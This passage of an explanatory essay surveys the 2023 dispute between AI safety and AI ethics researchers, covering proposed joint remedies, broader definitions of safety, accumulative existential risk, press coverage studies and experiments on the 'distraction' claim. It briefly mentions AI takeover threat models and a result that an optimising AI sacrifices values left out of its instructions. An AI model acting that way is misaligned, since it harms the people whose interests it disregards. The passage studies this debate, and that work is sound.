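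The method uses a risk matrix, a grid that sorts dangers by likelihood and potential damage. Sætra and Danaher tentatively gave human extinction by runaway AI a low likelihood and a very high impact. They gave discrimination by AI systems an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. Managers can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to somebody else or stop the activity that causes it. A company could therefore accept the extinction statement and still tolerate the risk for now, whereas the pause letter asked companies to stop an activity temporarily. Governments can also use liability law and bans.

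Placing a risk on the grid requires estimating its likelihood, and the two sides disagree about how likely runaway AI is. Anyone who shares LeCun's estimate will put it in a corner where doing nothing is sensible, while anyone who shares Tegmark's will rank it above almost everything else. People can therefore use the grid to see where they disagree, but not to decide what to do. Even seeing where they disagreed would have improved on much of the argument in 2023, when people often attacked each other's motives without saying how likely they thought the danger was.

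Sætra and Danaher knew that some critics would refuse to take part. For people who see risk as political, choosing which dangers to measure already favours somebody. Bender had said that those warning of extinction were "not natural allies" of people working on present harms, and Gebru and Torres had linked longtermism to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher saw only a slim hope of a détente with such critics, an idea they took from the researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas. The two sides would push together for a few shared goals, such as audits of algorithms or bans on military uses of AI, while still disagreeing about the rest.

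### Remedies that serve both sides

Gary Marcus, a sceptic of language models who had signed the pause letter, had reached a similar position. At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman testified, Marcus called for a safety review before companies release a system widely, as with new drugs, and for an agency that could recall products. A regulator with those powers could act against either a biased system or a dangerous one, so its supporters wouldn't have to agree about superintelligence.

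Three law professors, Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), made this case in more detail in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, with examples of rules that would reduce both kinds of harm. One was red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. They may find that it produces toxic text, but also that it gives away dangerous information or is easy to manipulate. Another was liability for accidents, which gives a company a reason to test carefully, whatever the harm. The three also thought that addressing both kinds of harm together would be politically easier. Once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it as new dangers appear, and fear of catastrophe may win support for regulation from people who care little about discrimination or privacy.

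In *AI Risks*, an essay on Schneier on Security that first appeared in *The New York Times* in 2023, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders divided the public argument into three factions. "Doomsayers" feared extinction, "reformers" worried about present harms, and "warriors" talked about national security and competition with China, some sincerely and others for money. The third faction is a useful addition because someone who wants to beat China can quote a warning about AI's power without wanting anyone to slow down.

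Schneier and Sanders thought society was "big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time". They wanted companies to be more open about how they develop AI and legally responsible for what it does. They also proposed a "public option", a publicly run AI project to compete with the companies.

Schneier had signed the extinction statement in May, but in this proposal he and Sanders sided largely with the reformers and called the doomsayers' hype a misguided bet. They also brought up Elon Musk's reported views on who should have children, which have nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. A commenter on Schneier's site made a better point in response, writing that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years and so could worry about it without caring especially about the far future.

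Engineers have found cases where addressing one kind of risk impedes work on the other, although Tokson and colleagues saw little reason to think it would. In their study of papers from the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic language had made models more biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a system learn in a way that is both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone.

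Laws can conflict too. Tokson and colleagues considered deterring open-source AI, which is hard to control, a possible benefit of regulation. But open models are one of the few ways to use AI without depending on a large company, so people who worry about concentrated power may not want to deter them.

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech raised another problem, which Sætra and Danaher discuss. He said that research money and attention are limited, and that a focus on existential threats implies that other harms are not happening or don't matter. This objection is stronger against joint research budgets than against joint laws. A grant for studying deceptive machines can't also pay for a study of bail decisions, but an audit rule covering two harms may cost little more than a rule covering one.

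### A wider meaning of "safety"

Others wanted the two sides to share the word "safety." In 2023, Seth Lazar, who had co-written the May essay denying that extinction was an urgent priority, and Alondra Nelson, the former White House science official, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that the mostly technical agenda of AI safety could not answer questions about how to hold companies accountable or govern a technology that might transform society. They proposed a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes this as placing the risks of a technical system within the larger social systems it belongs to. Researchers would have to study a company's code, its incentives, and who holds power over whom.

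Vice President Kamala Harris made the most prominent attempt to broaden the meaning of "existential" in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which she said people called existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence. She then described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She said AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

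Harris openly used "existential" in both Hinton's sense and Whittaker's, so that neither group could accuse her of ignoring its concerns. She did not mention AI escaping human control. Both of the threats to humanity she named were things that people might do with AI, which made the speech easier for critics such as Lazar to accept but less satisfying to safety researchers who feared an AI takeover.

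Her announcements covered a similar mix of harms. They included a new AI Safety Institute to write testing standards, a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals and a duty on developers to give the government their safety test results. Ten philanthropies had committed $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that the White House had already used this wide definition of safety in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety.

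Two weeks after the speech, Lazar and others brought safety and ethics researchers together at Stanford. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used a standard worry in AI safety to support a demand from AI ethics at the meeting.

A person may care about many things but be able to tell a machine to improve only some of them, perhaps because the others are hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a machine that keeps optimising will eventually sacrifice whatever its instructions leave out. The result can be arbitrarily bad for the person who gave the instructions. If each of those things matters to a different person, the same proof implies that a system designed without regard to some people will eventually make them worse off, not just deny them its benefits.

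This argument for giving affected groups a say is clever because anyone who uses the first version to explain why AI is dangerous has a reason to accept the second. Its weak point, as audience members noted, is that it assumes the things people care about are independent. If an excluded group wants much the same things as the included groups, the machine may serve it by accident.

Deep Ganguli of Anthropic also told the workshop how the company had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. It trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two performed equally well, and the public's model was slightly less biased on a standard test. The company had used a safety technique to partly answer a question that ethics researchers often ask, which is whose values a system follows. However, it kept only rules with enough agreement, and people at the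 workshop worried that this favours majorities.

Harding later defended the wide meaning on philosophical grounds in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), written with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and using AI. By this definition, someone who studies biased hiring software is a safety researcher. They think the definition matters because a field's name affects who gets its funding and whom politicians invite as experts.

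In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to show that AI safety research was already broad. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. They warned that if the public equates safety with preventing extinction, people who doubt that risk may resist safety measures altogether. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they searched for words such as "robust", which were bound to turn up many ordinary engineering papers. They also left out online forums, where much of the discussion about extinction takes place.

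Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, thought ethics researchers should reject "AI safety" as a shared term. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), written two weeks after Harris's speech, he wrote that the phrase was also the name of a well-funded, well-connected community that increasingly set the terms of debate. He feared that anyone who joined under that name would end up accepting the community's remedies, such as technical audits and reporting requirements. These would not address the surveillance and loss of worker power that, in his view, make AI profitable.

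Chen borrowed a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from lawless white mobs. According to Murakawa, this implied that lawful violence was acceptable, so reformers ended up modernising the police, and prisons grew.

One parallel isn't enough to show that the same will happen with AI, and Chen acknowledged that President Biden's executive order that autumn addressed housing, work and education. But he identified a real problem with the wide definition. Using one word for every harm leaves open which harms to address first, and the people with the most money and the best connections are likely to decide.

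### Ordinary harms that add up to a collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned whether the two kinds of harm are separate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end civilization. A decisive risk comes from a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligent machine turning everything into paperclips. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that each weaken society a little, until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

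Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes are so widespread that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. Criminals have taken over badly secured household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens trust them less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Disinformation has left them too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

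In this scenario, the damage spreads without any machine trying to take over, because the parts of society depend on each other and some problems reinforce themselves. For instance, when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Tegmark's worry about companies and armies handing decisions to machines is similar in that nobody has to intend the disaster.

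Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many regulators, each watching one part of society and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. The two systems could coexist. Under the second, the audits and complaints procedures that ethics researchers favour would also help to prevent a catastrophe.

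Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that disruption spreads fast, but it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years. Her 2040 scenario also relies heavily on events that aren't ordinary harms. It includes laboratories that use AI to make deadlier germs and a coordinated attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society.

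She accepts that tracking all these effects would be difficult and calls for simulations and early-warning signs. Until these exist, nobody can tell how close a society is to the point of no return.

The argument also has a drawback for ethics researchers who adopt it. Deborah Raji's objection to the extinction statement applies here too. A wrongful arrest is a serious injustice even if it does not contribute to the collapse of civilization, and Kasirzadeh herself notes that not all social risks have existential implications. If governments cared about present harms only as steps towards a collapse, they would have a reason to neglect many of them.

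### What came of the calls

In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which researchers in one field can treat the other:

- In radical confrontation, they try to discredit it.
- In disengagement, they don't address it.
- In compartmentalised coexistence, they mention its concerns or share a conference with it, but avoid the disagreements.
- In critical bridging, they set out the disagreements and look for problems to work on together.

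The researchers classified about 95% of the papers as disengaged. Among the rest, they found 72 examples of coexistence and only 59 of bridging. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%). Safety papers were more likely to attempt bridging (2.14% against 1.19%). This fits Häggström's impression that the hostility came mostly from the ethics side, though the great majority of papers on both sides contained none.

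The figure for disengagement makes the divide look more hostile than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they counted any paper that hardly discussed the other field as disengaged. An engineer who writes about noisy data without mentioning racial bias is probably not refusing to discuss it. The papers also go back to 2018, so the totals don't show whether the calls of 2023 changed anyone's behaviour.

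The bridging papers show where cooperation is easiest. About 30% of them dealt with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers. Many used a safety technique to ask whose values a system should have, as Anthropic did with its public rules. None of the 59 bridging papers covered defending models against deliberate attacks, a large subject in safety research.

In *Mind the Gap!* (December 2025), Roytburg and Miller measured how closely co-authorship links AI safety and ethics researchers. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. By this measure, the gap between the communities is real but modest.

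They also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people, because the top 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. That figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so it mostly shows that a few people connect most of any such network.

Some researchers now share a professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which holds an annual conference. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through the association. Even in this group, technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and tended to place less value on studies of human subjects. The gap is probably wider among researchers who would never attend a joint conference. Roytburg and Miller noticed that the association's call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

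The two sides found it easier to agree on what to oppose. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which had taken opposite sides over the 2023 letters, both opposed the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Opposing the ban took much less agreement than writing a law together, since each group could defend the states' right to regulate AI while hoping for different regulations.

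## How the press covered the dispute

News stories in 2023 usually presented the dispute as one between people who feared that AI would kill everyone and sceptics who thought this was nonsense. Opinion was more varied than that. Lazar and Bengio both took present harms and a possible AI takeover seriously, and LeCun rejected the warnings for reasons that Gebru and Bender hardly shared. Reporters have to simplify in short stories, but they did so in different ways, and their choices affected whom they quoted.

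### Four treatments of the same story

Roose broke the news of the extinction statement in *The New York Times*, under the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". He began by quoting the one-sentence statement, then listed the chief executives who had signed it, and then mentioned Hinton and Bengio. The only two people he quoted by name were Hendrycks, who had organised the statement, and Altman, from his Senate testimony. He gave critics one short paragraph and named none of them, writing that "some skeptics" thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers.

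Like the BBC, Roose merged two separate objections. He attributed both to the same unnamed sceptics, which made the disagreement look like a choice between two sets of concerns. "Industry leaders" was also a narrow description of the signers, most of whom were academics.

Other outlets presented the statement differently that day. The Associated Press' *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) called the people giving the warning "experts". The web address of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ends with the words "is it a marketing ploy". Vice quoted Luccioni, Bender and Raji by name.

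Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review published Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, which had a more sceptical headline. It begins "Who's afraid of the big bad bots?" and lists famous people who had given warnings, including a California congressman and a former president of Estonia. The first critics to appear are LeCun, Gomez and Whittaker. LeCun and Gomez worked for companies that build AI, while Whittaker had spent years fighting such companies. The three agreed on little except that the talk of extinction was baseless, though a reader could easily have taken them for allies.

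The magazine clearly favored the ethics researchers. Its newsletter, which OODA Loop reposted, said that an extreme view had become "a mainstream talking point" and that Whittaker "sums it up nicely".

Of the four, *The Washington Post* gave an ethics researcher the most prominent place. Nitasha Tiku's July 2023 article, which the Anchorage Daily News also ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), described how donors were paying for AI safety clubs at universities. According to the forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, the subtitle mentioned "a billionaire-backed movement" recruiting students "to fight killer AI". Tiku called the danger "purely hypothetical".

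Tiku first quoted Paul Edwards, a Stanford scholar who helped teach a class on human extinction, and then Gebru, who said, "The conversation is just hijacked." A defender, Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for much of the safety work, came third, followed by a student organiser, Gabriel Mukobi. This more or less reversed the order in *The New York Times*, which had begun with the people warning of extinction and followed them with replies from unnamed critics.

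Her article is less two-sided than its headline, since all three men discussed here took both the immediate and the theoretical risks seriously. Edwards called AI surveillance and autonomous weapons "ultraserious" and said that a machine takeover was "not happening", but by the end he thought universities should make room for AI safety. His teaching partner, the epidemiologist Steve Luby, seemed to find the extinction arguments persuasive, and had reordered his lessons so that students would see the imminent risks too. Levine said that racist algorithms deserved a strong response and had the same root cause as the theoretical dangers, because in both cases systems did not behave as their programmers intended. Many ethics researchers would reject that diagnosis because they also blame institutions.

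Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticized reporters for rarely mentioning the rich donors behind the warnings. Tiku, however, named five of them.

*Time* had the most dramatic presentation. Its 12 June 2023 cover read "The End of Humanity", with the letters "a" and "i" glowing in the last word, above the question "How Real is the Risk?" Twitter users objected at once, and TheWrap reported on a few of their posts under the headline *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News*. The headline was unfair, because *Time* had asked how real the risk was.

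The articles inside *Time* were more varied. In *The AI détente* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer began his list of the biggest risks with the loss of reliable information, on which democracy depends. Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, argued in *Survival of the Fittest* (2023) that humanity was already on its way to giving up its dominance. He asked readers to imagine a chief executive who starts by letting an AI assistant draft emails. *Time* published the essay within two weeks of the statement's release.

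### "Doomers" and "ethicists"

The press also needed short names for the two sides. "Doomer" was already internet slang for a gloomy or apathetic person, and TheWrap explained the word to readers after someone tweeted "Tech doomers at it again" about the *Time* cover. Hendrycks used it himself when he told Roose that people were wrong to think there were only "a handful of doomers".

Most people who used the word "doomer" were hostile. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a determined critic of the warnings, wrote in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* that "AI Doomers became media heroes". An essay in Salon (2024) placed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in "the doomer camp" and noted that he had led an early funding round for Anthropic. The label also covered Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down every large training run. Readers could learn little from it about what either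 man wanted, and couldn't tell whether someone put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 95%. The label is still in use, and appears in the web address of an April story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about safety campaigners who work with video creators.

"Ethicist" sounds more respectful, but it made technical claims seem like moral objections from people who left the technical questions to others. Tiku wrote of "Gebru and other AI ethicists", and *The Wall Street Journal* had written in 2022 that "AI ethicists and researchers" were warning about hype, as if these were two groups. Gebru is a computer scientist and Bender a linguist, and much of what they said in 2023 was a technical claim about what language models can and cannot do. The label also didn't reliably show where someone stood. Alan Winfield and Raja Chatila, who do work on the ethics of robots, had both signed the pause letter.

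Some of this vocabulary came from the factions themselves. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders noted that the factions avoided each other's words. Some described the dangers of AI in terms of safety, and others in terms of ethics, security or economics.

Neither name suited the industry's optimists, who thought AI would do enormous good and that fear would slow it down. The press usually grouped them with the sceptics. Tiku, for example, gave the investor Marc Andreessen one sentence, right after Gebru's complaint about racist algorithms, and introduced him as one of the "other skeptics". The press had no name for people who feared both kinds of harm, or for a sceptic like Gary Marcus who had signed the pause letter.

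### What researchers found when they counted

Four articles can't represent the coverage as a whole, and the larger studies seem at first to contradict each other. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) found that Spanish newspapers mentioned risks to civilisation and humanity more than any other kind. But *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) ranked existential risk fifth of six categories in news from 27 countries. In Britain, *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) classed 37% of headlines as "impending danger". *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that the language of danger became more common after ChatGPT came out. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found only a few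 mentions of a threat to humanity in three leading American newspapers.

The researchers were counting different things at different times:

| Study | Sample | Period | What they counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| García-Orosa and colleagues | 2,705 texts from six Spanish newspapers | December 2022 to November 2023 | 547 statements that used the word "risk" and made clear who or what was at risk |
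| Allaham and colleagues | 16,312 English-language articles reporting harm from AI | January 2022 to October 2024 | Articles mentioning each type of harm, with GPT-4o doing the sorting |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from 18 free English-language news sites | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | Words for danger in sentences about AI, using language software and a hand-checked sample |
| Roe and Perkins | 671 British headlines | 1 January to 30 May 2023 | The main theme of each headline, in the authors' judgement |
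| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* | July 2021 to June 2022 | Costs, benefits and sources, which three graduate students coded |

Much of the gap between Spain and the 27 countries disappears when both figures are expressed as shares of articles. In the Spanish study, 152 of the 547 statements (27.7%) concerned civilisation or humanity. In the larger study, 7.24% of the articles mentioned an existential risk. Even if each of the 152 statements came from a different article, they would appear in fewer than 6% of the 2,705 Spanish texts. The comparison is rough, because the Spanish sample includes articles that mention no harm and a reporter can write about extinction without using the word "risk".

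The ranking also depends on how García-Orosa and colleagues defined their categories. Their top category, risks to civilisation, covers much more than extinction, including autonomous weapons, disinformation campaigns and espionage. They split harm to people into two categories, with 145 statements about individuals and 57 about social groups. Combined, these would have ranked first, with 37% of the total.

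The 27-country ranking has its own weaknesses. Allaham and colleagues started with twelve categories and dropped six because GPT-4o sorted them too unreliably. One of the six was "structure and power", which covers one of the ethics researchers' main concerns, so its rank is unknown. The team also retrieved only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages.

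The British figure is the easiest to misread. Roe and Perkins counted any headline that predicted serious disruption, such as "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", so the share about extinction must be lower than 37%. They studied only headlines, which editors write to attract attention, and stopped collecting them on the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement. Another 26% of the headlines explained what a product was or did, and 11% were about bad uses or failures, such as ChatGPT's false claim that a mayor had been jailed for bribery, which led him to threaten to sue.

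Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage on 18 sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The average number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month. The share of articles with at least one expression of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and words like "warn" became about three times as common. Two of the researchers then read 400 of the sentences that expressed danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it.

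Part of that increase came from mentions of concrete problems such as fraud and abuse, and part from unspecified threats, which rose from 13–16% of the sentences about danger before ChatGPT to 28–31% afterwards. Some of these sentences were probably about extinction, but a phrase like "the risks of AI" could also refer to many other dangers.

Coverage also varied by type of newspaper. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study, examined 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers, half of them national and half regional. Its index measured how far a headline presents AI as a mysterious being that acts by itself. After ChatGPT's release, the index rose by 61% in the regional papers and fell by 7% in the national ones.

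The American study's sample ends five months before ChatGPT came out, so it offers a starting point for comparison but no evidence about 2023 itself. Vicsek and colleagues found bias, marginalisation or inequality discussed in a quarter of the articles from that earlier year, and AI's technical shortcomings in more than half. Words like "superintelligence" hardly appeared. Close readers of these newspapers would have known about biased algorithms well before they heard that AI might end humanity, which helps explain why the warnings felt so sudden.

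### Did extinction dominate the news?

People on both sides thought fear of extinction had come to dominate the discussion. Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that it had taken over media coverage in 2023. She quoted Robert Wiblin, of the effective altruist careers group 80,000 Hours, who had said that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate".

The counts for the whole period don't support this. In the 27-country sample, discrimination and bias appeared in 13.0% of the articles and privacy in 13.6%, each nearly twice the figure for existential risk. Economic harm appeared in about a quarter. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database and found only about 200 British newspaper articles since 2007 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". Roe and Perkins had collected more than three times as many AI headlines in five months.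 Nerlich's search would have missed stories that used only the word "extinction", but the difference is large.

However, the complaint was close to the truth for a few weeks at a time. The Spanish team's monthly figures show three peaks, in April, May and November 2023. About 39% of the statements in those months concerned civilisation or humanity, compared with about 18% in the other nine months. The pause letter explains the April peak, and the Bletchley summit explains much of the November one. Hinton's departure and Altman's Senate testimony are the more likely main causes of the May peak. García-Orosa and colleagues connect it to the extinction statement, but that came out on 30 May, too late to be the main cause.

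Article counts also don't measure prominence. A *Time* cover and a paragraph deep inside a business section each count as one item, although many more people see the cover. So someone who remembers the 2023 coverage as mostly about AI extinction may be right about the front pages but wrong about the rest.

Attention to the extinction warnings did not last. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described 2023 as a period that had ended, and said people had since started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Campaigners seem to have agreed that attention had faded. Andrea Miotti, who runs the safety group ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". His group had sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The lull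 may have been brief, since by September Axios was reporting that the extinction debate had spread to a wider audience.

### Were ethics researchers shut out?

None of these studies counted ethics researchers as a separate group, so the evidence here is weaker. In the Spanish newspapers, companies supplied 21.5% of the voices on AI risk and academics 15.9%. But the academics include Nick Bostrom and any critics of his, so the total does not show who got more space.

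The best-known ethics researchers had access to the press. Reuters, the Associated Press, Vice and *The Washington Post* all quoted at least one of them by name during the dispute, and Rolling Stone built a long article around several. The introduction to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), which discussed how to cover AI as an existential story, quoted Bender's *Scooby-Doo* tweet almost in full. Gebru and Mitchell had already published an article in *The Washington Post* in 2022, urging journalists to hold power to account instead of "falling for the bedazzlement" of AI systems.

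The ethics researchers' complaint is stronger if it is about the role the press gave them. Most of the 2023 stories were about someone else's warning and brought them in to react to it, which made it hard for them to raise subjects of their own, such as whether anyone should be building these systems at all. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester reached a similar conclusion after studying *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. In the university's *Less hype, more drama*, he says that the papers presented AI as inevitable rather than simply hyping it, and that this served the big technology companies. He thinks they should have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance". Gebru and her co-authors had made much the same objection to the pause letter.

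Evidence from long before Hinton left Google also supports Whittaker's charge that the press listens to famous men. Ryazanov and colleagues cite Brennen and others' study of thirty years of British and American news. The ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the coverage in both countries, and women made up only 6% of the experts.

Activists, campaign groups and members of the public were more clearly missing from the coverage than safety or ethics researchers. In the American sample from before ChatGPT, 155 of the 208 articles cited someone from a company and eight cited an activist. The choice of sources probably affected what the articles said, since 71% of those whose only sources had a stake in the product were mainly favourable. In Spain in 2023, García-Orosa and colleagues counted 183 contributions from business, 39 from members of the public or users of AI, and 32 from charities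 and campaign groups.

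## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics in 2023, from Emily Bender to the editors of *Nature*, thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Their argument depends not just on the warnings getting a lot of coverage, but on present harms getting less of something as a result, such as public concern, space in the news, money or lawmakers' time. Critics rarely specified which. Researchers have tested only the effect on public concern reasonably well, and there the argument mostly fails. The critics have a better case about who sets governments' agendas, but that is much harder to measure.

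### The argument as premises and a conclusion

In their study of popular objections to the warnings, Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the argument roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to write bills about AI that doesn't exist yet.
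2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both of its premises. For each claimed effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anybody. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates about their own industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually did so by playing down the dangers.

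They doubt the claim about politicians partly because in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic harm from the largest models. The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bill reaches the governor only after both houses have passed it, so California's legislators had already spent a good deal of time on catastrophic risk.

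They object to the second premise because one cause can sometimes gain attention or money without another losing it. A rule against present harms might also make a catastrophe less likely. They accept that there will be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about today's models may want developers to remove biased and toxic text from the training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

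All four effects in this reconstruction concern the conduct of investors, companies and politicians. It leaves out the simplest version of the argument, which Blake Richards and his co-authors made in their Noema essay: people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so it tends to gather in one place. However, they mostly worried that climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration would lose attention, rather than other work on AI. They conceded that arguing about rogue machines could be useful because it gets policymakers and the public to think about AI safety, though they feared it might backfire.

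### Worry and attention

Psychologists call the zero-sum model the "finite pool of worry". In this model, people have limited emotional resources, so the more they worry about one threat, the less they worry about others. The rival hypothesis is that worry spreads, so someone frightened by one danger from AI may become more suspicious of the whole technology, including the software that screens job applicants. The paper *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* sets out both hypotheses and describes the earlier evidence as mixed.

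The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether a new worry displaces existing ones. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, found much the same in Britain. They surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. People rated climate change as serious as before on three of four measures. On the fourth, the threat to themselves and their families, the average rating fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145%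 in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. The climate protests of 2019 had probably raised the earlier figure, so the pandemic may not explain the whole drop.

People can stop talking about a danger while remaining just as worried about it, so a survey that finds steady concern about biased algorithms can't show that newspapers or ministers are still spending time on them. But extinction and bias, unlike a virus and climate change, are concerns about the same technology and often the same companies, so worry about one seems more likely to spread to the other.

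### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the largest test of the distraction claim that deals with AI itself. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans; Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

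Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about present dangers such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines but had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ only in subject.

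Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

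As expected, people who read the headlines about extinction rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3 on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, with adjusted P-values in brackets. A P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested.

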